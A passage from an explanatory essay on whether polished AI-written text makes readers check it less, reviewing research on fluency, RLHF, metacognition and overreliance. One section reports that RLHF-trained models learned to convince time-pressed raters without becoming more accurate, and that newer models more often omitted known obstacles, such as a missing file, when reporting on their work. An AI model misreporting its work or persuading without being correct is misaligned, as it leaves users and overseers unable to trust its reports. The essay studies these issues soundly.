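Evidence from science is harder to interpret. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before peer review. The researchers estimated from the wording of each abstract whether a language model had helped to write it. They measured the complexity of the writing by reversing the Flesch reading-ease score, so longer sentences and longer words counted as more complex. Their proxy for quality was whether a paper posted since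 the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI help, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for field and month, and it also appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference.

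Writing that scores as complex on this measure is harder to read, so a reader of the ordinary papers who took ease as a sign of quality would have been slightly misled. The study is therefore poor evidence that ease was a good guide to scientific merit. It is better evidence that a surface feature that used to accompany expertise can indicate something different once a model can produce it.

Kusumegi and colleagues could not establish cause and effect. Their method almost certainly misses text that authors have heavily edited. The most complex AI-assisted papers might be those whose authors let the model do most of the writing and revised least, in which case haste would explain the complexity. The data also end before more advanced reasoning models arrived.

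*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) examined 69,209 articles in health informatics and suggests that AI assistance is not simply a marker of lower-quality work. AI could still make style a worse guide to which papers are good, even without making papers worse on average. But reviewers need such a guide more than they used to. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors posted between 36% and 60% more papers after they began using language models, depending on the archive.

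### Training that rewards style

Developers don't set out to make wrong answers look good, but a common way of training chatbots can have that result. After a model has learned to predict text, they put it through a further stage, called post-training, to turn it into a useful assistant. Often this includes asking people to compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict the choices by giving each answer a score, *r*. In the usual version:

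P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as A's score increases relative to the other. The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

The score reflects whatever made people choose one answer over another. Correctness raises it when raters can recognise which answer is correct. But suppose a rater has three minutes to compare two answers that give different costs for replacing a nurse. She can't tell which figure is correct, so she picks the clearer, better organised answer. Over thousands of such comparisons, the chatbot gets better at writing clear, organised answers without necessarily getting better at finding the right figure. Raters have less influence in mathematics and programming, where developers can often reward answers that pass an automatic test.

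Studies of models that are now several generations old found signs of the problem. Hosking and colleagues reported in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) that an assertive tone distorted raters' perception of how many factual errors an answer contained. Wen and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training on human feedback made models better at convincing people with limited time that an answer was correct, but no better at the task itself.

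More recent work shows how strongly post-training affects style. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models from before and after post-training continue the same human-written openings at similar lengths. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 9.2% of the continuations from the original models and 98.5% of those from the post-trained ones.

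The researchers could also undo much of this change by suppressing a pattern of internal activity that distinguished the post-trained models while they were writing. In 8 of 11 models, this cut the share of text that Pangram flagged by 73 to 98 percentage points, and the text still appeared relevant and coherent. Developers can apparently change a model's style without changing everything else about its answers. But a detector measures how recognisable a style is, not how easy it is to read, and the experiment can't show whether raters had rewarded style at the expense of accuracy.

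Polished output can also hide gaps in the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI found the two models, released in November 2026, more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work, although they performed about the same on most tests of whether they behave as intended. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives a missing file as an example and says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

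These findings point to a kind of error that a reader can't find by reading the page more closely. If the file on agency nurses was missing and the report leaves that out, every sentence in the report may be clear and true even though the total is too low. The findings don't establish that human ratings caused the omissions.

### When the model is usually right

It doesn't follow that people should check everything. Models have become much more accurate, and checking takes time. Suppose the manager needs ten minutes, worth about £5, to trace a figure to its source, and a wrong figure that slips through costs the hospital £300 on average. If a check always finds the error, it is worth doing when:

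probability of an error × cost of the error > cost of checking

When 10% of figures are wrong, a check saves a manager £30 on average and is clearly worthwhile. When 1% are wrong, it saves £3, and she does better to skip it. A manager who checks less as models improve may therefore be acting sensibly, but a study that recorded only how often people check would not show this.

A reader should base her confidence on the model's record. If 99% of its figures are right and the wrong ones read just as smoothly, a smooth figure has a 99% chance of being right, the same as before she read it. She also needs the record for the same kind of task. A model could be right 99% of the time about employment law and much less often about the cost of replacing a nurse, yet write equally well about both.

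A high average also doesn't help her find the errors that remain. If 10 of 1,000 figures were wrong, and polish were still as informative as in the example before language models, 20% of the correct figures and 70% of the wrong ones would be in rough text. That text would contain 205 figures, 7 of them wrong. This 3.4% error rate is above the 1.7% at which a check pays for itself, so she would check all 205 for £1,025. The 3 errors she missed would cost £900, for a total of £1,925.

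If all 1,000 figures read equally well, no group stands out as worth checking. She checks nothing, and the 10 errors cost £3,000. That is less than the £5,000 she would have spent checking every figure when 10% were wrong, but £1,075 more than she would pay if the wrong figures tended to look rough.

She can choose what to check on other grounds, such as how much depends on a figure. If the report recommends a pay rise mainly because replacing a nurse costs 38% of the nurse's salary, that figure is worth ten minutes of checking, even if the passage reads smoothly.

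### Learning from experience

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that regular users learn how far to trust a particular system if they find out whether its advice was right. Students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. The fifth conversation tested how much the students now relied on it.

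When students felt unsure about the questions and never learned the correct answers, a chatbot that had been right in four conversations persuaded 90% of them in the fifth, and one that had been wrong in all four persuaded 89%. In a later experiment with 420 students, the chatbot used the last conversation to argue against an answer that the students had given correctly and confidently. When students got feedback after each conversation, the chatbot with a good record persuaded 67% of them and the one with a bad record persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which is not a reliable difference.

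In a survey after the first of these two experiments, the students without feedback said the always-wrong chatbot had made incorrect statements more often than the always-right one, yet they had followed its advice just as readily. Every chatbot wrote fluently, so the experiments can't show whether polish made bad advice harder to recognise.

The employers on Freelancer.com get something like this feedback, because they soon see whether the code works, and they did come to value written proposals less. The hospital manager probably gets none. A wrong turnover cost goes into next year's budget with hundreds of other estimates, and if the budget falls short, nobody is likely to trace the shortfall to the 38%.

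## How could ease lead someone not to check?

With little or no feedback, the hospital manager has to decide whether to trace the 38%. Psychologists have offered two accounts of how people decide that they have thought enough. In one, an answer that comes quickly brings a feeling of rightness, and that feeling ends deliberation. In the other, people estimate whether more effort would be worthwhile, usually without putting the estimate into words. Polish should lead people to check less if it works through the feeling, but it could lead them to check less or more if it works through the estimate.

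### The feeling of rightness

Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, compare the way people monitor their own thinking to a thermostat. A thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches the furnace on or off. People similarly keep track of how their thinking is going, and start or stop working on a problem accordingly. An intuitive first answer comes with a feeling of rightness, the sense that it is correct. People tend to think further when this feeling is weak and move on when it is strong.

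The feeling can be strong even when the answer is wrong. *What makes us think?* (Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2015) discusses a problem in which researchers have tested 995 nurses and 5 doctors and pick one of them at random. The person picked, Paul, is 34, well spoken and devoted to his career, and he lives in a beautiful home in a wealthy suburb. People tend to say he is more likely to be a doctor than a nurse. But there are 199 nurses for every doctor, so the description would have to fit doctors 199 times as often as nurses to make the two equally likely.

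In 2011 Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook studied problems like this with a two-response method, which Wang and Thompson (2019) explain in *Fluency and Feeling of Rightness*. Participants give a quick, intuitive answer and rate how right it feels, then see the problem again and answer with as much time as they need. The researchers measure how long the second answer takes and whether it differs from the first. With only a final answer, they could not tell whether the person had reconsidered.

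People who rated themselves surer of their first answer spent less time rethinking it and were less likely to change it, and this held for several kinds of reasoning problem. When the researchers split each person's first answers at that person's median time, the faster half had higher ratings. On problems like Paul's, where the numbers and the description suggest different answers, people answered more slowly at first, rated their answers lower, spent longer rethinking them and changed them more often than on problems where both suggest the same answer.

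People can answer quickly by using a shortcut that has little to do with logic. Suppose that some artists are beekeepers and that all chemists are artists. Many people conclude that some beekeepers are chemists, perhaps because they favor a conclusion with "some", which is more cautious than "all". The conclusion does not follow, because it is possible that none of the artists who keep bees are chemists. Ackerman and Thompson describe an experiment in which, when a conclusion fitted this shortcut, people reached it faster, felt surer of it and reconsidered it less, whether or not it was valid. They add that on difficult tasks, the correlation between people's confidence and their accuracy can be zero.

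It is less clear that the feeling of being right stops people from checking. Answering quickly might produce both a strong feeling and, separately, a reluctance to go back. Wang and Thompson tried to change the feeling without changing the speed. In each of four experiments, 64 people judged whether the conclusions of 32 short logical arguments were valid. After each answer, they saw a question that mentioned an arbitrary percentage, either low (10% or 20%) or high (80% or 90%). In two of the experiments, participants then rated how right the answer felt from 0 to 100 and said whether they would like another try.

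Seeing a high number raised people's ratings but didn't affect how often they wanted another try. The speed of their first answer predicted both outcomes. One reading is that ease directly affects whether people want another try, and the feeling they report is mostly a by-product. But an arbitrary number can also change how people use a rating scale, so participants may have written down a higher figure without feeling any surer. Participants also never got another try, and choosing one takes less effort than making one.

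Response time is an imperfect measure of how easily an answer comes to mind, because it includes whatever happens afterward, such as hesitating over the answer. Stewart raises this problem in *Speed of Response does not Affect Feelings of Rightness in Reasoning* and concludes that total response time doesn't determine the feeling of rightness. The feeling seems to depend on how easily the answer comes to mind.

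### Ease of answering and ease of reading

A question can be easy to read but hard to answer. In *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues*, Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues (2013) tested whether ease of reading and ease of answering have the same effects. They gave people reasoning problems in a form that was either easy or hard to read. In some of the experiments, they also recorded how quickly people came up with their first answer and how right it felt.

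| | When the first answer came faster | When the problem was easier to read |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of rightness | Stronger | No detectable difference |
| Time spent thinking | Less | Usually less |
| Changes of answer | Fewer | No detectable difference |

People spent longer on the problems that were hard to read, but the extra time did not lead them to change their answers. Their feeling of rightness followed how easily they came up with an answer rather than how easily they could read the problem. Whether difficult fonts ever improve reasoning is disputed.

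Alter, Oppenheimer and Epley, who had earlier reported that hard-to-read problems make people reason better, objected that ease of reading helps make an answer come easily. Thompson, Ackerman and colleagues (2013) disagreed in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency in the monitoring*, arguing that an answer comes quickly because it is believable, familiar or habitual, and that clear print doesn't bring an answer to mind by itself. Their data support this view. People gave their first answers equally fast whether the print was clear or hard to read, and a difference in time appeared only when they reconsidered.

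The two teams also measured confidence differently. Alter's team asked separate groups, who weren't solving the reasoning problems, how confident they felt or expected to feel, and found less confidence when the material was hard to read. Thompson's team asked the people solving the problems and found no difference in confidence. Thompson's measure is closer to what a reader experiences while deciding whether to keep thinking.

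This is a reason to doubt that a clean font and tidy layout give readers of AI text a feeling of rightness, but it is less relevant to wording. Ackerman and Thompson cite research in which unfamiliar terms in a problem weakened the feeling, so a model that replaces technical terms with everyday words might strengthen it. Plain wording could also help readers understand a question, and they might then answer it faster.

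Thompson and colleagues suspect that people spent longer on hard-to-read problems because the print made them uneasy, but that most used the extra time to justify the answer they already had. Pennycook and colleagues' three-stage model allows for this. A problem first brings one or more intuitive answers to mind. If the answers conflict, the person may notice. If she does, she thinks analytically, which can lead her to either defend her first answer or overturn it.

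On this model, the 38% is unlikely to trigger analytic thinking because it seems reasonable to the manager and no other figure comes to mind. The smoothness of the prose may matter very little. If she remembered that last year's estimate was 20%, she would probably notice the conflict however well the sentence read.

### From one's own answer to a machine's

In all of these experiments, people judged answers they had come up with themselves. The manager read the 38% on the page, so it did not have to come to mind, quickly or slowly. To apply the research to her, we have to assume that reading a claim involves coming up with some answer of her own.

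A reader of polished AI output may ask herself, without quite noticing, whether a figure is plausible, and immediately answer "yes". That "yes" is her own answer to an easy question, and it could feel right in the way that a quick answer to a logic problem does. She would then go on as if she had judged the figure's accuracy, when she had only judged its plausibility. This is a reasonable guess, but the two-response experiments don't test it. A direct test would have people judge a supplied answer quickly, rate how right their judgment felt, and then reconsider it with the sources available.

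The reader could also infer something from how the other party seems to have reached an answer. Mata and Almeida (2014) studied such inferences between people in *Using metacognitive cues to infer others' thinking*. They used puzzles such as this one: a bat and a ball cost 110 cents together, and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball, so how much is the ball? Many people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5. In the first study, 81 people read something about how a stranger had approached a puzzle or usually thought, for example that he had taken quite some time over it or that she usually followed her gut feelings, and guessed the stranger's answer. They then solved the puzzles themselves.

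Participants who solved both misleading puzzles guessed 77% of the time that a careful stranger had found the correct answer, while those who solved neither never guessed this. This is partly because they didn't know the correct answer, but it also means that the information about the stranger's care was useless to them, since they assumed that everyone, careful or hasty, had thought the same thing they did.

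If this carries over to AI text, signs of hesitation or second thoughts would mainly help readers who already suspect that another answer is possible, and a finished report usually contains few such signs. It may not carry over, because Mata and Almeida's participants were guessing what a person had answered, and people may not think of a machine as careful or hasty at all. Their study shows that people can use such signs to judge someone else's thinking, but not that a feeling of rightness passes from one person to another, let alone from a machine to a reader.

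### Estimating whether effort will pay

The other account starts from the fact that thinking is tiring and takes time. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013) set out the main version in *The expected value of control*, a theory of what a region at the front of the brain does. "Control" here means directing one's attention and thought towards a goal when habit or first impressions would lead elsewhere. On their theory, people exert control according to what they expect to gain from it, minus what it costs:

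EVC(signal, state) = Σ P(outcome | signal, state) × value(outcome) − cost(signal)

The signal is the kind and amount of mental effort a person might exert, such as ten minutes of careful checking. The state is her situation, including what she already believes. P(outcome | signal, state) is the probability of a particular result if she makes that effort in that situation, and the value is how good or bad the result would be for her. The Σ means that she multiplies each possible result's probability by its value and adds up the products. She then subtracts the cost of the effort and chooses the effort with the highest total, which may be no effort at all.

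Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, tested two of these terms separately. Participants did the Stroop task, naming the colour of a word's letters while ignoring the word itself, such as "red" in green letters. Before each word, a symbol showed whether success would earn $0.10 or $1.00, and whether payment would depend on performance or chance. People responded faster when more money was at stake and when their own performance decided whether they got it.

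The differences were tiny, about 5 to 15 milliseconds in the first two studies, but they appeared in both and again in a third. They are also relevant to checking, because a manager who believes she could never find the source of a figure has little reason to look, even if a mistake would be expensive. Ackerman and Thompson similarly suggest that people form an early impression of whether they can solve a problem, and that this influences whether they try.

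The two accounts may describe the same process. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) reviews models in which a person values a bit of thinking by how much it should improve her decision, minus the effort it takes. In one of these models, the feeling of knowing something helps people decide whether to keep searching their memory for it. Similarly, the manager could experience a low estimate of error as a feeling of rightness, and use that feeling when she weighs the benefit of checking against the effort.

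### A simple form for checking

The earlier calculation for the manager assumed that a check always finds the error. Real checks can miss. Let *p* be the chance, as she sees it, that a figure is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would find the mistake if there is one, *L* the loss she would avoid by finding it, and *c* the cost of checking. If she doesn't check, her expected loss is *p* × *L*. If she does, it is *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, for the mistakes that she misses, plus *c*. Checking is the better choice when:

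*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Take one of the report's minor figures, the number of agency shifts on a single ward. A mistake in it would cost the hospital £100. The manager thinks she has a 60% chance of finding a mistake if she looks, and looking takes eight minutes, worth £4. Suppose that she would put the chance of an error at 15% if the figure had arrived in rough notes, but at only 5% in a polished report:

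| How the figure arrives | *p* | Expected benefit (*p* × *d* × *L*) | Cost (*c*) | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough notes | 0.15 | £9 | £4 | Yes |
| Polished report | 0.05 | £3 | £4 | No |
| Polished report that is also quicker to check | 0.05 | £3 | £2 | Yes |

In the last row, clear prose halves the time she needs to check the figure, perhaps because she can easily see which ward and month it refers to. Checking is then worthwhile again, even though she still thinks an error is unlikely. Polish can therefore make her more or less likely to check, depending on whether it lowers her estimate of the chance of error by more than it lowers the time she needs to check.

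It could also change *d*. Clear headings might help her notice that two totals disagree, but a model that smooths over a gap in the data removes something she might have spotted. If *d* fell from 0.6 to 0.3 in the last row, the expected benefit would be £1.50 and the check would no longer be worth £2.

Skipping the check is a mistake only if polish has lowered her estimate of the error rate and the true rate hasn't fallen to match. If the true rate is still 15%, she gives up an expected gain of £5 each time she skips the check.

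Clear prose makes a claim easier to understand, but tracing the claim may mean asking the payroll department for its records, which takes just as long however well the sentence reads. Clear prose probably helps most with checks that a reader can do on the page.

### Explanations that are easier to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of how the effort of checking affects people's reliance on AI, using a simulated AI system. Earlier studies had generally found that explanations don't stop people from accepting wrong AI advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that the explanations in those studies had taken almost as much work to check as the original task. For example, checking a long explanation of a short passage saves no effort over reading the passage itself.

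In one experiment, participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the route, as a highlighted line on the maze or as a list of written directions such as "left, up, right". When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

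Highlighted routes reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, but made no detectable difference in small and medium-sized ones. This fits the view that overreliance depends on the effort of checking, because people can solve a small maze almost as fast as they can follow a line through it, while a large one takes considerable effort without the line. Written directions did not help at any size. In the medium and large mazes, people who read directions accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw a highlighted line, although both groups could in principle follow the route to the wall.

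In a further experiment, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and participants accepted none of the wrong suggestions. Only 15 people saw this version, so the true rate may be a little above zero. Another experiment, with 114 people, varied the benefit, and participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them $0.50 than when it earned $0.01.

These results are good evidence that people respond to how much effort checking takes and how much they gain from it, but they are weaker evidence about polish. A highlighted line through a maze is easier to follow than a list of directions, but it also makes a mistake easy to see. A well-written paragraph can be easy to follow while its mistakes stay hidden. The maze task also puts everything needed to check the answer on the screen, whereas the manager has to look outside the report to check the 38%.

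The participants also knew roughly how often the AI was wrong, because they practised with it first and learned after each maze whether their answer was right. The researchers tried to keep trust constant too, for instance by calling the AI's answers "suggestions" and not giving it a name. These controls make it easier to isolate the effect of the effort that checking takes, but they also mean the study can't show what happens when a polished answer makes people think errors are rarer than they are.

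### Doubt matters more than cost

In the checking inequality, *p* multiplies everything on the left, so a reader who sees no chance of an error has no reason to check, however little effort checking takes and however large the loss. Sirota, Juanchich and Holford (2023) provide some evidence for this in *Rationally Irrational*, a paper on why people leave their reasoning errors uncorrected.

The participants solved puzzles and then got an unexpected chance to change their answers. One puzzle says that Mary's father has five daughters and names four of them, Nana, Nene, Nini and Nono. Many people say the fifth is called Nunu, but she must be Mary. In the first experiment, 1,210 participants got 37% of the puzzles right at the first attempt, although their average confidence was 73 out of 100.

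When people tried the puzzles again with no help and no bonus, they corrected 13% of their errors. A bonus of 10p for each right answer raised this to 16%. Telling them that a common wrong answer, such as "Nunu", was wrong raised it to 23%, and combining the hint with the bonus raised it to 27%. So giving people a reason to doubt their answer helped more than paying them to get it right, at least at 10p a puzzle.

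The second experiment, with 1,753 participants, varied how much effort it took to correct an answer. Some people learned which of their answers were wrong and read a full explanation of the correct one. Some also had to sort ten words into categories every time they changed an answer. The researchers chose this task because it took about as much effort as a reasoning puzzle.

| | No chore | Chore for each change |
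|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 21% of errors corrected | 18% |
| Full explanation | 95% | 85% |

Even people who knew that they were wrong, and knew the right answer, sometimes left the error in place to avoid the chore. The effort of correcting it explains this more easily than a feeling of rightness does. But feedback made a much larger difference than the chore to whether people corrected their errors. Asked why they had not corrected them, people without feedback mainly said that their answer wasn't wrong, while people who had read the explanation and faced the chore mainly said that changing it would take too much time and effort.

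The manager belongs in the top row because nobody has told her that the 38% is wrong, so making the check a little easier might not change much. These were people's own answers, though, and someone may be quicker to doubt a chatbot than herself. The chore was also artificial, and it came only after the person had decided to make a change. Checking a report takes effort before the reader knows whether there is anything to correct.

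### Advice that replaces a search

People may check less after receiving AI advice even if polish has no effect on them. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) mathematically models someone who receives advice, decides how much more information to gather, and then acts. This person is fully rational and knows exactly how reliable the advice is, so a misleading feeling can't affect her, but the advice can still make her decisions worse.

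Their example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. There is a 10% chance that the condition is severe, in which case treatment is worth 3, and a 30% chance that it is mild, in which case treatment is worth 1. In the remaining 60% of cases, treatment does harm and is worth −3. Doing nothing is worth 0. Without AI, the doctor pays for some tests, which tell her more about the patient but leave some uncertainty.

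Now an AI always tells her correctly whether the condition is severe. If it is, she treats. If it isn't, the patient has a one in three chance of being a mild case, and treating would be worth (1/3 × 1) + (2/3 × −3), or about −1.67. Further tests could still pick out some of the mild cases, but treating each one is worth only 1, too little to justify the cost of testing. So she orders no tests and doesn't treat.

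| | Tests without AI | AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality of the decision | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Cost of gathering information | 0.244 | 0 |
| Quality minus cost | 0.120 | 0.300 |

The doctor is better off because she no longer spends anything on testing, but her patients are worse off because the quality of her decisions has fallen by 17.6%. The tests had been worth doing because they could find both severe and mild cases. Once the AI took over the more valuable half of that job, the other half alone didn't justify testing. A hospital manager could behave the same way if an AI report answered her main question and she stopped looking for the smaller things she would have found along the way.

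In this model, advice never lowers the average quality of decisions when there are only two possible states of the world, for example that an applicant will repay a loan or won't. There must be at least three states before advice can turn attention away from something that matters. The guarantee also requires the person to know how reliable the advice is, so it doesn't apply to a manager who believes that 5% of figures are wrong when the true rate is 15%.

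Chen and colleagues also model advice that takes effort to interpret, and they find that making it easier to interpret can lower the quality of decisions. When advice is hard to interpret, a person may ignore it and gather her own information. When it becomes easy, she uses it and stops gathering. They prove only that this can happen for some combinations of payoffs and costs, and they don't estimate how often it does. Still, the result shows that a clear report is easier to check but also easier to use without checking, two effects that the single letter *c* doesn't distinguish.

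### Telling the explanations apart

A weakness of the payoff account is that it can explain anything the manager does unless someone measures what she believes. Whether or not she checks, we can assume she did what she thought was worthwhile. If an experiment found that people check polished reports less than rough ones, they might think errors are less likely in polished reports, but they might also be in a better mood, expect the check to take longer, or trust AI more in general.

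To separate these possibilities, a researcher could put the same 20 figures into a polished report and a rough one, with the same length, tone and references. Before checking anything, participants would estimate how many of the figures were wrong (*p*), how likely they were to find a mistake (*d*), how long checking would take (*c*) and how much harm a mistake would do (*L*). Software would then record which sources they opened. If polish reduces checking by lowering its estimated payoff, readers of the polished report should expect fewer errors, and those whose estimates fall most should tend to check least.

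That would still be a correlation. A stronger test would control *p* directly by telling half the participants that exactly three of the 20 figures are wrong. If polish reduces checking because it makes errors seem rarer, it should have little effect on people who already know the error rate. If they still check the polished report less, something else is responsible. The researcher could similarly control *c* by giving everyone a one-click link to the right source. Frömer and colleagues' experiments are a useful model because they varied the reward and the usefulness of effort independently.

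Varying the stakes would give a sharper prediction. With the numbers from the ward example, if checking either document costs £4, the rough notes are worth checking when a mistake would cost more than about £44, and the polished report only when it would cost more than about £133. Polish should therefore matter mainly between those two amounts, because below £44 neither document is worth checking and above £133 both are. People's estimates would differ, which would blur these thresholds, but the effect should still be largest at moderate stakes. If ease worked by changing mood instead, there would be no particular reason to expect that pattern.

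Mood should also affect unrelated tasks, so someone whom a pleasant report has put at ease should be less careful when checking, say, a restaurant bill straight afterwards. General trust in AI should instead affect how people check everything from the same system. If one system produced a polished passage and a rough one, more trust in the system should reduce checking of both, while a lower estimate of error for polished text should reduce checking of the polished passage only. Showing the two side by side might exaggerate the contrast, as mixed lists may do in experiments on repetition, so some participants should see only one kind of passage.

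The questions could change the result, because a person who has just estimated how many figures are wrong may start looking for errors. Wang and Thompson had a similar worry and ran two of their four experiments without asking how right the answers felt. An experiment on polish would also need a group that receives the report without these questions and uses it as they normally would.

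## Do people overrate polished AI answers?

People often say they trust an AI answer because it looks good. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) describes 16 people who used AI assistants for help with software. Fourteen of them assumed one of the two assistants was right because its answer was well formatted, and one participant kept trusting ChatGPT after it recommended a menu option that did not exist. But both assistants always wrote clearly, so the study can't show whether the same people would have trusted a messy answer less.

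Readers can overrate polished answers in two ways. They may believe them too readily on average, for instance by thinking that 90% are right when only 70% are. They may also lack discernment, giving wrong answers much the same ratings as right ones, even if their average rating is accurate. Neither mistake shows that polish is the cause. To show that, researchers have to compare a polished answer with a rougher one, or at least change one part of the polish and keep the rest. Readers may also check answers they rate highly. The hospital manager, for example, could find the 38% very believable and still look for its source.

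### Fluent truth and fluent fabrication

In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether people can tell true text from false text when both are well written. They gave 81 people three short academic summaries each, about silk, matcha and quantum computing, and asked them to rate each one from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries were true, and the researchers made up the others to match them in length, tone and scholarly style. The false history of silk, for example, credits an emperor of a "Hua Dynasty" that never existed.

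Each participant saw one summary with nothing added, one under a "Made with AI" banner and one beside an evidence display. The display showed how many of the summary's claims had support, such as five out of five, and named a few sources.

| | False summaries | True summaries | Gap | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 | −0.21 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 | 0.68 |
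| Evidence display | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 | 1.82 |

With nothing added, people rated the fabrications slightly higher than the truth, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = .43). The *p*-value implies a 95% interval of very roughly −1.7 to 0.7 for the gap (truth minus fabrication), so readers may have had a little discernment or none.

Every summary was fluent, so the experiment can't show whether fluency raised anyone's ratings. Zhang and colleagues would have needed clumsy versions of the same summaries to test that. Several participants said they judged a text by how well it was written. But the researchers had excluded people who called themselves experts, and someone who knows little about matcha doesn't have much else to judge by. Participants might have rated everything about 6 because they had no idea how good the summaries were.

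The choice of topics also makes the ratings hard to interpret. When nothing was added, the false summaries were always about silk or matcha, and the true one was always about quantum computing. Under the banner, the true summaries were about silk or matcha, and the false one was about quantum computing. The quantum summary got the lower rating both times. If we assume that topic, truth and the banner each add or subtract a fixed amount, the four averages imply that people rated silk and matcha about 1.1 points above quantum computing and true summaries about 0.6 points above false ones, and that the banner made almost no difference. This is only one way to read a small set of ratings, but it suggests that participants could tell true summaries from false ones to some extent, and that the choice of topics hid this.

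The evidence display produced a much larger gap, 4.15 points. All the false summaries beside the display were about matcha, but topic alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The researchers set the display by hand, giving full marks to true summaries and none to false ones, so it was always right and a participant who trusted it didn't need to judge the text. The result is good evidence that people will use a simple signal of support when they have one, but the size of the gap is closer to an upper limit than to what a real product would achieve.

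Zhang and colleagues did build a working version of the score behind the display. A model splits an answer into separate claims and runs a web search for each. Every source gets a weight, *w*, which multiplies its reputation (1 for a government site or Wikipedia, 0.1 for Reddit) by the cube of the share of the claim's key names that appear in the search result. The model also answers the same question five times, and *P* is the share of pairs of answers that contradict each other. Then:

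score = (1 − *P*) × tanh[ (1/5) × Σ over claims (Σ over sources *w*)^1.2 ]

The tanh function keeps the result below 1. Suppose an answer makes five claims, and each has one reputable source that matches it perfectly. The sum is 5, a fifth of that is 1, and tanh(1) is 0.76. If 3 of the 10 pairs of answers contradict each other, the score falls to 0.53.

The researchers tried this on 200 answers, 41 of which another model judged false. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores better than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. The full score had an AUC of 0.54, with an interval of 0.43 to 0.64, so it was barely better than guessing, if at all. Counting sources doesn't help much when many websites repeat the same mistake. Using only the contradictions between repeated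 answers worked better, with an AUC of 0.60.

### Making the output rougher

Machine translation gave researchers an early way to vary fluency separately from accuracy, because a translation can be smooth but wrong, or clumsy but roughly right. In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) showed 89 people five machine translations of news passages, one at a time. Four of the translations were good and were the same for everyone. For the fourth passage, one group saw a good translation, another saw a fluent but misleading one, and the third saw a clumsy one that was closer to the original meaning. After each translation, participants rated their trust in the system, then saw a human translation and rated their trust again.

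The clumsy translation cut average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31, a *d* of nearly 0.9. The misleading one cut it by only 0.21, which did not differ reliably from the change in the group that saw a good translation. People seem to have lost much more trust over a fault they could see than over one they could find only by comparing two texts.

The clumsy translation was also hard to understand, however. Half of the people who had understood all the other passages picked the wrong meaning for this one, so they had good reason to think less of the system. Martindale and Carpuat also did not test whether the misled participants understood the human translation. Some may not have noticed that it contradicted what they had just read, since their trust in the misleading translation barely changed after they saw the correct one (from 3.00 to 3.11). The study used only one passage for each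 kind of fault, so the result could depend on the passage. Trust recovered as soon as the next good translation appeared.

*Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) reports newer experiments that distorted video instead of text. In the first, 333 people watched an actor give a short lesson about viruses, either in the original recording or in a version with a faint moving copy of the picture laid over it. The distortion lowered the average rating for ease from 87 to 57 out of 100, and for credibility from 6.2 to 5.8 out of 7. The drop in credibility may reflect suspicion as well as reduced fluency. Of the people who saw the distorted version, 74% thought someone had digitally altered the video, compared with 14% of those who saw the original, and people who suspected an alteration tended to find the video less credible.

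Another experiment makes suspicion the likelier explanation. Wegmann and colleagues replaced the actor's face and voice with AI-generated ones, which looked and sounded slightly wrong. Credibility fell from 6.18 to 5.64, at least as much as in the first experiment, but people found the video about as easy to follow as the original. A typo in the manager's report might work the same way. She can read past it without effort, but it could make her wonder whether anyone had checked the numbers.

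Studies that put errors or difficult wording into chatbot answers give little support to the fluency account. *Style Over Substance* (2023) compared answers with different errors and lengths. Expert raters prioritized factual accuracy and had trouble spotting spelling and grammar mistakes. Mistakes that readers don't notice can't make them suspicious, although they might still slow their reading a little.

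In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking and colleagues varied both the complexity and the tone of the answers. Raters were somewhat less likely to mark an answer as containing errors when they found it more complex, which is the opposite of what we would expect if ease made answers believable. Perhaps people can't find mistakes in sentences they struggle to follow, or perhaps they take difficult language as a sign of expertise. The link was weaker than the one for an assertive tone, and it is a correlation with the raters' own impressions of complexity.

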